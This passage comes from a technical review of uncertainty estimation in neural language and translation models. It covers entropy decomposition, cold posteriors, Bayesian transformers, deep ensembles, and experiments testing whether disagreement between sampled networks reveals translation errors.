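| IVON | About the same as AdamW | Two sets (means and variances) | $K$ |
| BLoB | Slightly more than LoRA | Adapter plus one deviation per entry of $A$ | $K$ |
| IVON-LoRA | About 1% more than LoRA | Two sets of adapter weights | $K$ |
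| Bayesian-LoRA | About 1.2 times LoRA | Adapter plus about 0.42 million parameters | $K$ |
| Laplace approximation | One run plus a pass through the data | One set plus curvature estimates | $K$ |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ sets (or $M$ adapters) | $M$ |
| Gaussian fitted to checkpoints | One run, usually extended | Mean weights plus estimates of spread | $K$ |

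## What theory says disagreement between sampled networks can reveal

Sampling several networks shows where their predictions differ. Information theory describes exactly what these differences add to a single network's probabilities, and it shows that the differences do not reveal some errors.

### Splitting entropy in two

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

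It is 0 bits when one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Write $p_w$ for the prediction of a network with weights $w$, and $\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_q[p_w]$ for the average prediction of the sampled networks. The entropy of the average has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H[p_w]\big]}_{\text{average entropy per network}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

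The mutual information is how much learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the output, on average. It also equals the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from $\bar{p}$, so it is zero only if all the networks make the same prediction. Researchers usually read the average entropy as data uncertainty and the mutual information as model uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this approach to Depeweg and colleagues.

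Two networks and two possible answers are enough to show how the measures behave:

| Probability of the first answer | Total uncertainty | Average entropy per network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from one network, 0 from the other | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 from both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 from both, but the answer is wrong | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If two sampled networks each put all their probability on a different answer, at least one is wrong, and more training data might show which. If both give the two answers equal probability, there may be two good translations. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each answer in both cases, so a user who sees only the average can't tell them apart. The best theoretical argument for sampling weights is that it can separate these cases, which a single deterministic network can't do because its mutual information is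 zero by construction.

When both networks are certain of the same wrong answer, every measure is zero. No other score computed from their predictions would do better, because two networks that are certain and right would give identical predictions. Sampled networks can share an error because the training data repeats a false statement, because the approximate posterior is too narrow to include any network that answers differently, or because the draws are adapters on the same frozen model.

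More data doesn't necessarily help. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and model uncertainty vanishes. If most of the training texts make the same mistake, the networks will come to agree on it. They can also agree on a wrong answer when no setting of the weights can represent the truth (misspecification). *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes how overly restrictive models can produce predictions that concentrate away from the truth.

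Bayesians reply that misspecification is a fault of the model and that its effects can be limited. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews methods that make the posterior more robust, but acknowledges that even some very complex models may be misspecified. A more robust posterior would reveal a shared error only if it gave some probability to networks with a different answer.

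*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures divergence between predictors more than ignorance. Suppose the sampled networks' probabilities for "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a natural way to represent knowing nothing about the right predictor. The average entropy per network is then 0.72 bits, and the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If there are instead two networks, one giving "yes" a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, the mutual information is 1 bit, even though this pair excludes every intermediate probability.

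Networks sampled from a wide distribution over weights can still make identical predictions. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a posterior spread evenly over all such rearrangements of one network, where the weights vary but the predictions have zero variance. Disagreement therefore has to be measured on outputs. Even then, the type of uncertainty that is useful depends on the task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts from the user's decision and its losses, and concludes that mutual information with the weights is a useful but suboptimal guide to which data to collect when the goal is good prediction.

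### From single tokens to whole texts

The decomposition holds for whole texts as well as single tokens, but only if each sampled network stays fixed for the whole text. In the earlier example, one network gave each of a text's two tokens probability 0.9, and the other gave each 0.1. Averaging over whole texts gave 0.41, but averaging token by token gave 0.25. The results differ because the first token is evidence about which network is right. By Bayes' rule, it raises the weight on the first network from 0.5 to 0.9. The second token then has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the whole text has probability $0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$. Token-by-token averaging keeps both weights at 0.5.

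Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, write the two averages as

$$p_{\text{text}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, w)\Big], \qquad p_{\text{token}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, w)\big]$$

Only the first is fully consistent with the decomposition for whole texts. They still used the second to generate text because it gave slightly better translations. This may be because beam search also works token by token.

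The choice can greatly change the measured disagreement. Suppose one of two equally weighted networks always writes "a" and the other always writes "b". The first token is enough to identify the network, so the mutual information between the weights and a 100-token text is 1 bit. With token-by-token averaging, the disagreement is 1 bit at every token, or 100 bits for the text. In general, the mutual information between $K$ equally weighted networks and a text can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 3.3 for ten networks, however long the text is. A sum of token-level disagreements can keep growing as the text gets longer, which is one way text length can distort the score.

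Exact calculation is impossible in any case. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are more than $10^{89}$ texts of 20 tokens, and the networks would have to score all of them. Malinin and Gales instead estimate entropy from $S$ sampled texts, and divide by length so that longer texts don't automatically look more uncertain. One estimator uses the probability of each sampled text:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{joint}} = -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s} \frac{\ln \bar{p}(y^{(s)} \mid x)}{L_s}$$

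The other takes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, averages it within each text to get a value $h_s$, and then averages over texts:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s} h_s, \qquad h_s = \frac{1}{L_s} \sum_{l} H\big[\bar{p}(y_l \mid y^{(s)}_{<l}, x)\big]$$

The chain estimator is less noisy than the joint estimator because it uses the whole distribution at each step. But the joint estimator responds more to the particular text, which matters if the user wants to know whether that text is wrong.

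Mutual information is harder to estimate, because its definition calls for texts sampled from each network separately. Malinin and Gales offer a cheaper version that averages token-level mutual information along texts from the combined model, but it doesn't converge on the true value however many samples one takes. They therefore propose a new measure, reverse mutual information:

$$M(y; w) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{KL}[\bar{p} \,\|\, p_w]\big]$$

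Reverse mutual information swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. The expectation is over texts from the combined model, so the user can reuse texts the model has already generated. If two networks give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the reverse version is 0.74. Their sum, 1.27, is the average divergence over all pairs of networks, counting each network's pairing with itself. Unlike mutual information, the reverse version has no upper limit, so a single network that gives a text near-zero probability can dominate the score. It also doesn't split total entropy cleanly into two parts.

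In practice, Malinin and Gales replace random samples with the $B$ texts from a beam search, and weight each by

$$\pi_b = \frac{\bar{p}(y^{(b)} \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \bar{p}(y^{(k)} \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

A higher $T$ gives less probable texts more influence, but these estimates still describe only a handful of likely texts. Ott and colleagues needed 10,000 samples to cover a quarter of a translation system's probability, so a beam of five must usually miss most of it.

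If $B = 1$, the joint estimate is just the average negative log-probability per token, which any deterministic network provides. Weight sampling may improve the probabilities in this score. In Malinin and Gales's own experiments, total uncertainty was better than disagreement at finding bad translations.

### Whether the exact posterior is worth approximating

All of these estimators take the sampled networks as given. A better approximation to the posterior should help only if the posterior itself predicts well, and Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, presented evidence that it doesn't. They sampled from

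$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

where $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior and $T < 1$ a "cold" one, like IVON's with $\lambda$ above $N$. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

In their text experiment, they trained a small network with convolutional and recurrent layers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 20,000 reviews, cut to at most 100 tokens, and tested it on 25,000. They sampled weights with a Markov chain method that adds noise to gradient steps. Predictions were best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, and the Bayesian posterior did worse than a single network from ordinary training. The comparison somewhat favors the single network, because they chose its best training epoch by its test results, but this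 doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures.

Wenzel and colleagues tested several explanations. Their diagnostics indicated that the sampling was accurate, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. Some evidence pointed to the prior, because the Bayesian predictions deteriorated quickly when they used fewer reviews, which gives the prior more influence. They also found that variational researchers had often cooled their posteriors by giving the KL term in the evidence lower bound a weight below 1, with published values from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$. Good results from these methods therefore aren't evidence for the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Cooling also makes the sampled networks more similar, which reduces the disagreement that is supposed to expose errors.

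Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came to the opposite conclusion using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more thorough sampling method. It treats the weights as a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior, and given enough time it produces exact samples. For the same film-review network, each sample took 24,836 steps, and each step used the gradient over the full dataset. Three chains of 400 samples required as much computation as about 30 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for ordinary training.

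At $T = 1$, the sampled networks had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than ordinary training, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and a variational approximation with independent Gaussian weights. Calibration error was similar across methods. In a separate test with a shorter chain at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors had slightly lower expected calibration error. The predictions also appeared to have converged, since 98% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard check that compares variation between chains with variation within them.

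Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images. When they reran the image experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code and turned augmentation off, the effect disappeared. Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, which didn't involve any. On that task, the same code with its default settings reached an accuracy of 0.855 and a cross-entropy of 0.35 at $T = 1$, compared with the 0.81 and 0.45 that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The Bayesian posterior can therefore do well on this task, although a colder one might have done better still. The studies also used different priors, with a variance of 1 for Wenzel and colleagues and 1/40 for Izmailov and colleagues.

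Later work suggests that the cold posterior effect has more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with curation, data augmentation or the prior alone. Curation means selecting examples with unusually clear labels, which makes the data less noisy than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect implies underfitting, meaning that the Bayesian posterior fits the data less closely than it should. It therefore treats cooling as a legitimate Bayesian correction for a badly chosen prior or likelihood.

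On balance, the evidence from text doesn't show that the exact posterior is bad, but it comes from one small classifier. Neither study tested whether disagreement between the sampled networks identified the misclassified reviews.

### How far practical approximations stray

Variational fits tend to understate variance, as explained earlier, and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of Izmailov and colleagues allow a direct check, though only on images. On a ten-class task, the variational approximation with independent Gaussians made more confident predictions than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The total variation distance between their predictions averaged 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance for a deep ensemble was 0.115, so the ensemble was closer to the Bayesian answer even though it has no explicit posterior.

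However, a closer match didn't mean better calibration. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions were underconfident, and the deep ensemble and the variational approximation were the best calibrated. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gave the most faithful posterior, was also the least accurate method on corrupted test images, at 70.9% compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 75.4% for the variational approximation. An overly narrow posterior therefore weakens disagreement as a signal, but it doesn't necessarily harm the averaged probabilities.

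Modern text generators are transformers, and early attempts to give them a variational posterior went badly. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, compared several methods on part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic network | 97.1% | 0.030 | −3.71 |
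| Ensemble of 30 networks | 97.1% | 0.026 | −4.24 |
| Gaussian variational posterior | 87.1% | 0.052 | −17.86 |
| Laplace approximation | 95.9% | 0.048 | −4.54 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 96.4% | 0.031 | −8.20 |
| Random attention weights | 96.8% | 0.029 | −3.97 |

The last method nearly matched the deterministic network, but it keeps the network's weights fixed instead of sampling them. It randomizes only the attention weights, which control how much each word influences the others.

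Cinquin and colleagues partly blamed the prior. They examined the weights of normally trained transformers and chose priors to match. For tagging, this improved the likelihood by at most about 2%, far too little to close the gap. The optimization may also have been at fault. On images of handwritten digits, the Gaussian posterior was 10.1% accurate, about the same as guessing, which looks more like failed training than a defect of Bayesian averaging. Shen and colleagues later trained large transformers with IVON, so the architecture doesn't rule out Gaussian posteriors.

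### Disagreement without a posterior

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect mutual information to an older, non-Bayesian concept. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Its inverse, divided by the number of training examples $n$, gives the approximate variance of the best-fitting parameters across different possible training sets. Jain and Bates prove that for large $n$ and $K$ possible answers,

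$$I(y; w) \approx \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of answer $k$, and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The result is in natural units, which are $1/\ln 2$ bits each. Doubling the data halves the mutual information, as one would expect of uncertainty that data can reduce.

With two answers, the formula becomes the variance of the prediction divided by $2p(1-p)$. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01, the mutual information is 0.0002 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times as much. The same spread leaves more uncertainty for further data to remove when the true answer is nearly certain.

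The bootstrap method of Jain and Bates estimates mutual information without a prior or a posterior. It gives each training example a random weight, retrains the network and repeats this many times. Under their assumptions, the mutual information across the retrained networks approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. They then split this estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the data.

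Jain and Bates fine-tuned TinyBERT, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters, to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics. They trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, and a deep ensemble of 25 on the original data. Among the networks trained on reweighted data, the part of the disagreement due to reweighting was about 0.37 times as large as the part due to random seeds. The deep ensemble's disagreement was about 0.88 times as large as the seed part, and ranking the test articles by either measure gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). They conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the model uncertainty.

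That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can represent the truth and that only one setting of the weights does so. Under those conditions, a perfect optimizer would reach the same weights from any seed, and the seed part would be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the larger part of the measured disagreement is Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks. If the seed part matters, many variational methods have a problem too. As *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) points out, approximate posteriors typically centre on one local optimum, so they would miss differences between networks that started from different weights. The paper adds that deep ensembles are valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases.

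A Bayesian can welcome the theorem, since it implies that with enough data the posterior measures something a non-Bayesian also cares about. The prior drops out of the formula only because its influence shrinks as data accumulate, so it may still matter with the few thousand examples of a typical fine-tuning task. Jain and Bates also observe that a Laplace approximation supplies the matrix used in the formula, and that the prior keeps this matrix stable when there are too few data to determine every weight. In principle, this would give the mutual information from one trained network without drawing any others, but they haven't tested it.

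### Uncertainty that isn't about weights

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia, and every sampled network gives "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" a probability of 0.5 each. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero. The user could remove the uncertainty by saying which Georgia they mean, even though the standard reading of zero mutual information is that nothing can reduce it.

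Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue from cases of this kind that the usual focus on weights is too narrow. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever some available experiment could reduce. The experiment might be a clarifying question, a different prompt template or a search for a document. If $c$ stands for the additional context, the reducible part is

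$$I(y; c \mid x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H[p(y \mid x, c)]\big]$$

In the Georgia example this is 1 bit. The same source of uncertainty can be reducible or irreducible, depending on whether the system can ask for clarification.

This weakens the case for variational generators, because a deterministic network can compute $I(y; c \mid x)$ by answering the question under several possible clarifications. It isn't an argument against Bayesian reasoning, though. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same mutual information as before, with context in the place of weights. The Bayesian reply is that nothing in Bayes' rule limits it to weights, and that one can treat both as unknown. If the context doesn't depend on the weights, the information they provide together is

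$$I(y; w, c \mid x) = I(y; w \mid x) + I(y; c \mid w, x)$$

The first term covers uncertainty about which network is right, and the second covers uncertainty about what the user meant. The harder problem is finding a realistic distribution over contexts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the language model could simulate the contexts, but a model that hasn't learned that Georgia is both a country and a US state won't generate contexts that distinguish the two.

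Broadening the definition doesn't help either when every network is certain of the same wrong answer in every context the system considers. The total entropy is then zero, and so is the mutual information, which can't exceed it. A retrieved document might still change the answer, because a language model's answers with and without it need not be consistent, but the original probabilities would have given the user no reason to look for it.

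## Translation experiments inside and outside the training domain

Machine translation is a good setting for testing whether disagreement between sampled networks reveals errors. Researchers can grade outputs against human translations, vary the amount of training data, and feed a system sentences from another domain or even the wrong language. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns transformers trained from scratch on one language pair, so it is a better guide to how the methods compare than to how well current systems translate.

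### Early findings on deterministic translators

Two early studies of deterministic translators reached opposite conclusions about calibration. Ott and colleagues found the models well calibrated in most respects, although the models spread probability too widely over individual sentences. In one test, the researchers replaced each occurrence of ten words in the training data with one of two artificial variants, in a fixed ratio, and retrained the network. Words sampled from the retrained network closely matched this ratio, so its probabilities were accurate in this case, but beam search distorted the ratio by producing the more common variant too often.

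Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) compared translation models' probabilities with how often the output matched the reference translation, and concluded that most of the models were badly calibrated at the token level. To correct this, they used a form of temperature scaling that varies the temperature from token to token. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue that the calibration error Kumar and Sarawagi used was designed for yes-or-no predictions and doesn't transfer easily to translation, and that Ott and colleagues usually had only one human translation to represent many valid ones. Neither Kumar and Sarawagi nor Ott and colleagues tested inputs unlike the training data, where the case for weight sampling should be strongest.

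### Comparing finished translations

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?* (Dutch for "What did you say?"), tested such inputs. They trained ordinary transformers with dropout and compared three scores:

- The beam score is the log-probability that the deterministic network gives to its own beam-search translation, divided by a length penalty of $((5+L)/6)^{0.6}$ for $L$ tokens.
- Sequence probability keeps the same translation and length penalty, but averages the translation's probability over several networks drawn by Monte Carlo dropout.
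- BLEU variance (BLEUVar) has each drawn network produce its own translation by beam search, and then measures how much these translations differ.

With BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 and $N$ translations $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of the same sentence,

$$\text{BLEUVar} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \big(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\big)^2$$

The sum counts each pair of texts in both orders because swapping them can change BLEU. It grows with $N$, so *Should We Trust This Summary?* (2021), which applies the measure to summaries, divides the sum by $N(N-1)$.

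Suppose three sampled networks translate one sentence as follows:

1. "The minister resigned late on Monday"
2. "The minister resigned late on Tuesday"
3. "Late on Monday the minister stepped down"

BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, with a penalty for texts that are too short. For the first two translations, these shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, so BLEU is $(1/3)^{1/4} \approx 0.76$ and its squared difference from 1 is about 0.06. The third translation shares no four-word sequence with either of the others, so without smoothing its BLEU with each is 0 and the squared difference is 1. The total over the six ordered pairs is $2 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 1 \approx 4.12$, or 0.69 per pair.

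Almost all of this disagreement comes from the third translation, which means the same as the first. The first two give different days, so at least one must be wrong, but the difference between them adds almost nothing to the disagreement. BLEUVar measures differences in wording, so it can reveal errors only to the extent that uncertainty about the meaning also makes the networks' wording vary.

Xiao and colleagues use consensus selection to produce a single output, choosing the translation with the smallest total difference from the others. Here the first two translations tie.

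### German sentences and Dutch ones

For the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on 4.6 million sentence pairs. It reached a BLEU score of 33 on a standard news test. They then gave it 3,000 sentences in Dutch, which it had never learned to translate. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the sentences look like plausible German to someone who speaks neither language.

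For a simple German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada, the sampled networks gave identical translations and BLEUVar was 0. A German sentence about vegan dishes scored 3,122 because the translations differed in small ways, such as "for everyone" and "for all". A Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617. Each network translated it into different, mostly nonsensical text, with fragments such as "rival" and "bankr" repeated many times.

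These scores are on a scale where the maximum for ten samples is 9,000. The table gives the averages by length of the output:

| Words in output | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German input | 2,580 | 1,867 | 1,614 | 1,508 | 1,503 | 2,794 |
| Dutch input | 4,772 | 5,388 | 5,580 | 6,039 | 6,706 | 7,043 |

If every pair of translations were equally similar, a score of 1,500 would correspond to a BLEU of about 0.59 between them, and a score of 7,000 to about 0.12. Even the shortest Dutch outputs score much higher on average than the longest German ones, so length can't explain the gap between the two languages' scores. Xiao and colleagues also say that BLEUVar isn't correlated with length. That seems right for German, where scores fall and then rise as length increases, but Dutch scores rise steadily.

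On the German test set alone, keeping the 20% of translations that BLEUVar ranked as most certain gave a BLEU of 42.87, compared with 32.06 for a random 20% and 29.62 for the shortest 20%. At 40% retention, the scores were 39.39, 32.26 and 32.38 respectively. BLEUVar is therefore informative even about ordinary input. The comparison doesn't include the beam score, so it doesn't show that the sampled networks beat the deterministic one.

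Xiao and colleagues made that comparison with retention curves. When they mixed the German and Dutch test sets, BLEUVar beat the beam score and sequence probability by a large margin, and the more certain half of its ranking was mostly German sentences. With a second system, trained on only 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary, BLEUVar was again clearly better, both on news and on European Parliament proceedings, where the beam score was erratic.

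### Where the deterministic score did as well

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report a less favourable result for the dropout measures. They trained an English-to-German system on the full 4.6 million sentence pairs and tested it on news, which resembles its training data. The beam score did slightly better than both dropout measures, even when those measures used five times as many samples. Users translating familiar material with a well-trained system would thus have generated many extra translations and got a slightly worse ranking.

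The advantage returned when Xiao and colleagues reduced the training set to 100,000 or 50,000 sentence pairs. It also appeared for English to Vietnamese with 133,000 pairs, mainly among the 20% of translations with the highest confidence. They suggest that with so few examples, even test sentences from the training domain are partly unfamiliar. This fits the theory, in which uncertainty about the weights matters less as data accumulate.

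BLEUVar fell as the training set grew, which also partly answers the objection that Monte Carlo dropout's masks don't depend on the data. Networks trained on more pairs apparently give translations that vary less under the same masks.

The experiments don't isolate the cause of BLEUVar's advantage. BLEUVar uses ten or more translations and the beam score uses one, so the two differ in the number of texts as well as the source of randomness. The graded translations also differ, because BLEUVar is paired with consensus selection while the other two scores keep the beam-search output. A higher retention curve could therefore be partly due to better translations rather than a better ranking.

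Sequence probability provides a cleaner test. It scores the same translation as the beam score and differs only in averaging over sampled weights. BLEUVar beat sequence probability by a large margin too, so weight sampling alone can't explain its success. The benefit must depend on something that averaging the probability of one text leaves out, which could be the disagreement between networks or simply the comparison of many finished texts.

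Computing BLEUVar on ten translations drawn from the deterministic network by word sampling would decide between these explanations. Xiao and colleagues didn't run this control, and neither did Malinin and Gales or Fomicheva and colleagues. The nearest measurement comes from Ott and colleagues, who found an average BLEU of 24.2 between word samples for English to German, compared with 32.1 between two human translators. Much of the extra variation between the samples may be unrelated to errors. Ott and colleagues didn't check whether the sentences with the least agreement had the worst translations, so it is unclear how well this version of BLEUVar would work.

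### Ensembles: finding errors and finding strange inputs

Malinin and Gales tested many more measures, using deep ensembles instead of dropout. They trained ten large transformers for each of two translation tasks, English to German and English to French, and six networks for speech recognition. Averaging the networks' predictions token by token raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.1 for German and from 45.4 to 46.5 for French, and lowered the word error rate on clean speech from 5.6% to 4.2%.

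The error-detection experiments replaced outputs with the reference, starting with the most uncertain, and computed the prediction-rejection ratio. The best measure was total uncertainty, estimated here as the average negative log-probability per token of the output under the combined networks. It scored 0.458 for German, against 0.289 for the best measure of disagreement, and 0.390 for French, against 0.324. The gap was smaller in speech recognition, where the scores on clean recordings, for example, were 0.659 and 0.610.

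Adding other likely translations to the estimate made no difference or made it worse, presumably because they provide little information about whether the chosen translation is good. The ensemble's most useful output for catching errors in this experiment was therefore the probability it assigned to the chosen translation. Malinin and Gales don't report how well a single network's probability would have done.

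Scores were lower for translation than for speech partly because a speech recording has one correct transcript, while a good translation can get a low BLEU score.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave a different ranking of the measures. The table shows how well four of them separated ordinary English news from other inputs to the English-to-German system, as AUROC (0.5 is chance):

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | BLEUVar |
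|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of recorded books | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| English with shuffled tokens | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French sentences | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 | 0.468 |
| German sentences | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.361 |

Total uncertainty fell far below chance for French and German because the networks copied these sentences with high confidence. Reverse mutual information, which compares each network's probabilities with the average, did much better because the networks all gave copying a high probability but differed in how high. BLEUVar misses such differences because it compares only the finished texts, which are identical if every network copies the input.

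The two systems failed in different ways, so this result need not contradict the Dutch experiment. The system that Xiao and colleagues trained produced varied nonsense, which BLEUVar detects easily, while the networks in the ensemble all made the same mistake. Neither study explains why one system produced nonsense and the other copied. The studies differ in translation direction, input language and method of obtaining several networks, any of which might matter.

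A further test supports copying as the explanation. Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German networks German sentences and had them score existing English translations instead of writing their own. The networks could not copy the input, and using total uncertainty to detect the unfamiliar pairs worked almost perfectly (0.989). When the networks scored a copy of the German sentence instead, detection fell to 0.113.

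Even disagreement is less reliable when copying is strong. In the English-to-French system, which had about ten times as much training data, reverse mutual information reached 0.948 for French inputs but only 0.678 for German ones. Deterministic systems can also filter out copies without a second network, as Ott and colleagues did by discarding candidate translations that overlapped with the source sentence by half or more. This filter wouldn't catch the shuffled English, where disagreement also had a large advantage.

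In speech recognition, where the networks can't copy their input, weight sampling did little to help detect unfamiliar recordings. Total uncertainty scored 0.979 on recordings of meetings, and reverse mutual information scored 0.974. Nearly every measure was close to perfect on French speech.

Malinin and Gales also tried an ensemble that takes much less compute to train, made from the last ten checkpoints of one training run. Its reverse mutual information scored 0.823 for German inputs and 0.732 for French ones, compared with 0.892 and 0.796 for separately trained networks. The two ensembles did not differ on the book transcripts. One training run thus gave most of the benefit for unfamiliar inputs, although each translation still required ten networks.

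### Agreement with human judgements

Fomicheva and colleagues avoided BLEU's problems by having professional translators rate each translation from 0 to 100. Their test sets had 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of six language pairs, with at least six ratings per sentence. They used Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs, though they found that using more than ten helped very little.

Their plain probability score is the average log-probability per token under the deterministic network. The dropout version rescores the same translation with $N$ sampled networks and averages the results:

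$$\text{D-TP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\ln p(y \mid x, w_n)}{L}$$

This comparison keeps the text fixed, so it separates the effect of sampling weights from the effect of having many texts. Because D-TP averages logarithms, it also penalizes disagreement between networks. If two networks both give a text probability 0.5, the average logarithm is −0.69. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5, but the average logarithm is −1.20. The difference is that text's contribution to the reverse mutual information.

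Fomicheva and colleagues also measured the similarity between translations from different sampled networks, much as BLEUVar does, but used METEOR, which can also count some synonyms as matches. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings. The "best single-run score" is the best of three scores from the deterministic network: plain probability, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, and the spread of the token log-probabilities within the sentence.

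| Language pair | Training pairs | Plain probability | Best single-run score | D-TP | Similarity of dropout translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 647,000 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.513 |
| Nepali–English | 564,000 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| Estonian–English | 880,000 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Romanian–English | 3.9 million | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 |
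| English–German | 23.7 million | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.172 |
| English–Chinese | 22.6 million | 0.257 | 0.301 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

D-TP beat plain probability for every language pair, which is the best evidence from translation that weight sampling itself improves a confidence score. The gain was modest for most pairs, however, and a better choice of deterministic score would have captured some of it. The average correlation over the six pairs is 0.413 for plain probability, 0.447 for the best single-run score and 0.489 for D-TP. (Choosing the best of three scores for each pair after seeing the results flatters the deterministic network somewhat.)

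One example shows why the spread of token probabilities can help. Two Estonian–English translations had average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, but human ratings of 62 and 1. In the bad translation, the network gave high probabilities to common function words, which offset the low ones it gave to the words that carried the meaning.

Comparing the sampled networks' translations worked best for Sinhala and Nepali, the pairs with the least training data. For English to German, it did worse than plain probability. Correlations for that pair were low under every method, partly because nearly all of the translations were good, which left little variation to predict. Disagreement in probability alone, measured as the variance of the log-probability across dropout runs, did worse than plain probability for all six pairs, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.36 in absolute value. This agrees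 with the ensemble results, where total uncertainty was better than disagreement at finding errors.

The size of the gain from dropout is uncertain. For Estonian it was 0.156 on the full test set, but only 0.044 in a later comparison on 400 of the same sentences (0.526 with dropout and 0.482 without). That comparison also included an ensemble of four networks, which reached 0.538 and produced the best translations. Fomicheva and colleagues also had the deterministic network write one translation of each sentence by sampling words, and scored it with its own probability. This reached 0.533, slightly above D-TP, but the comparison isn't fair, because sampling lowered the average human rating from 59 to 42, and a wider range of quality may be easier to predict. The result does show that a high correlation between probability and quality doesn't require several sets of weights.

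When Fomicheva and colleagues trained the Estonian system for 60 epochs (passes through the data), translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between probability and quality kept falling. An overtrained deterministic network is therefore an unfairly weak baseline.

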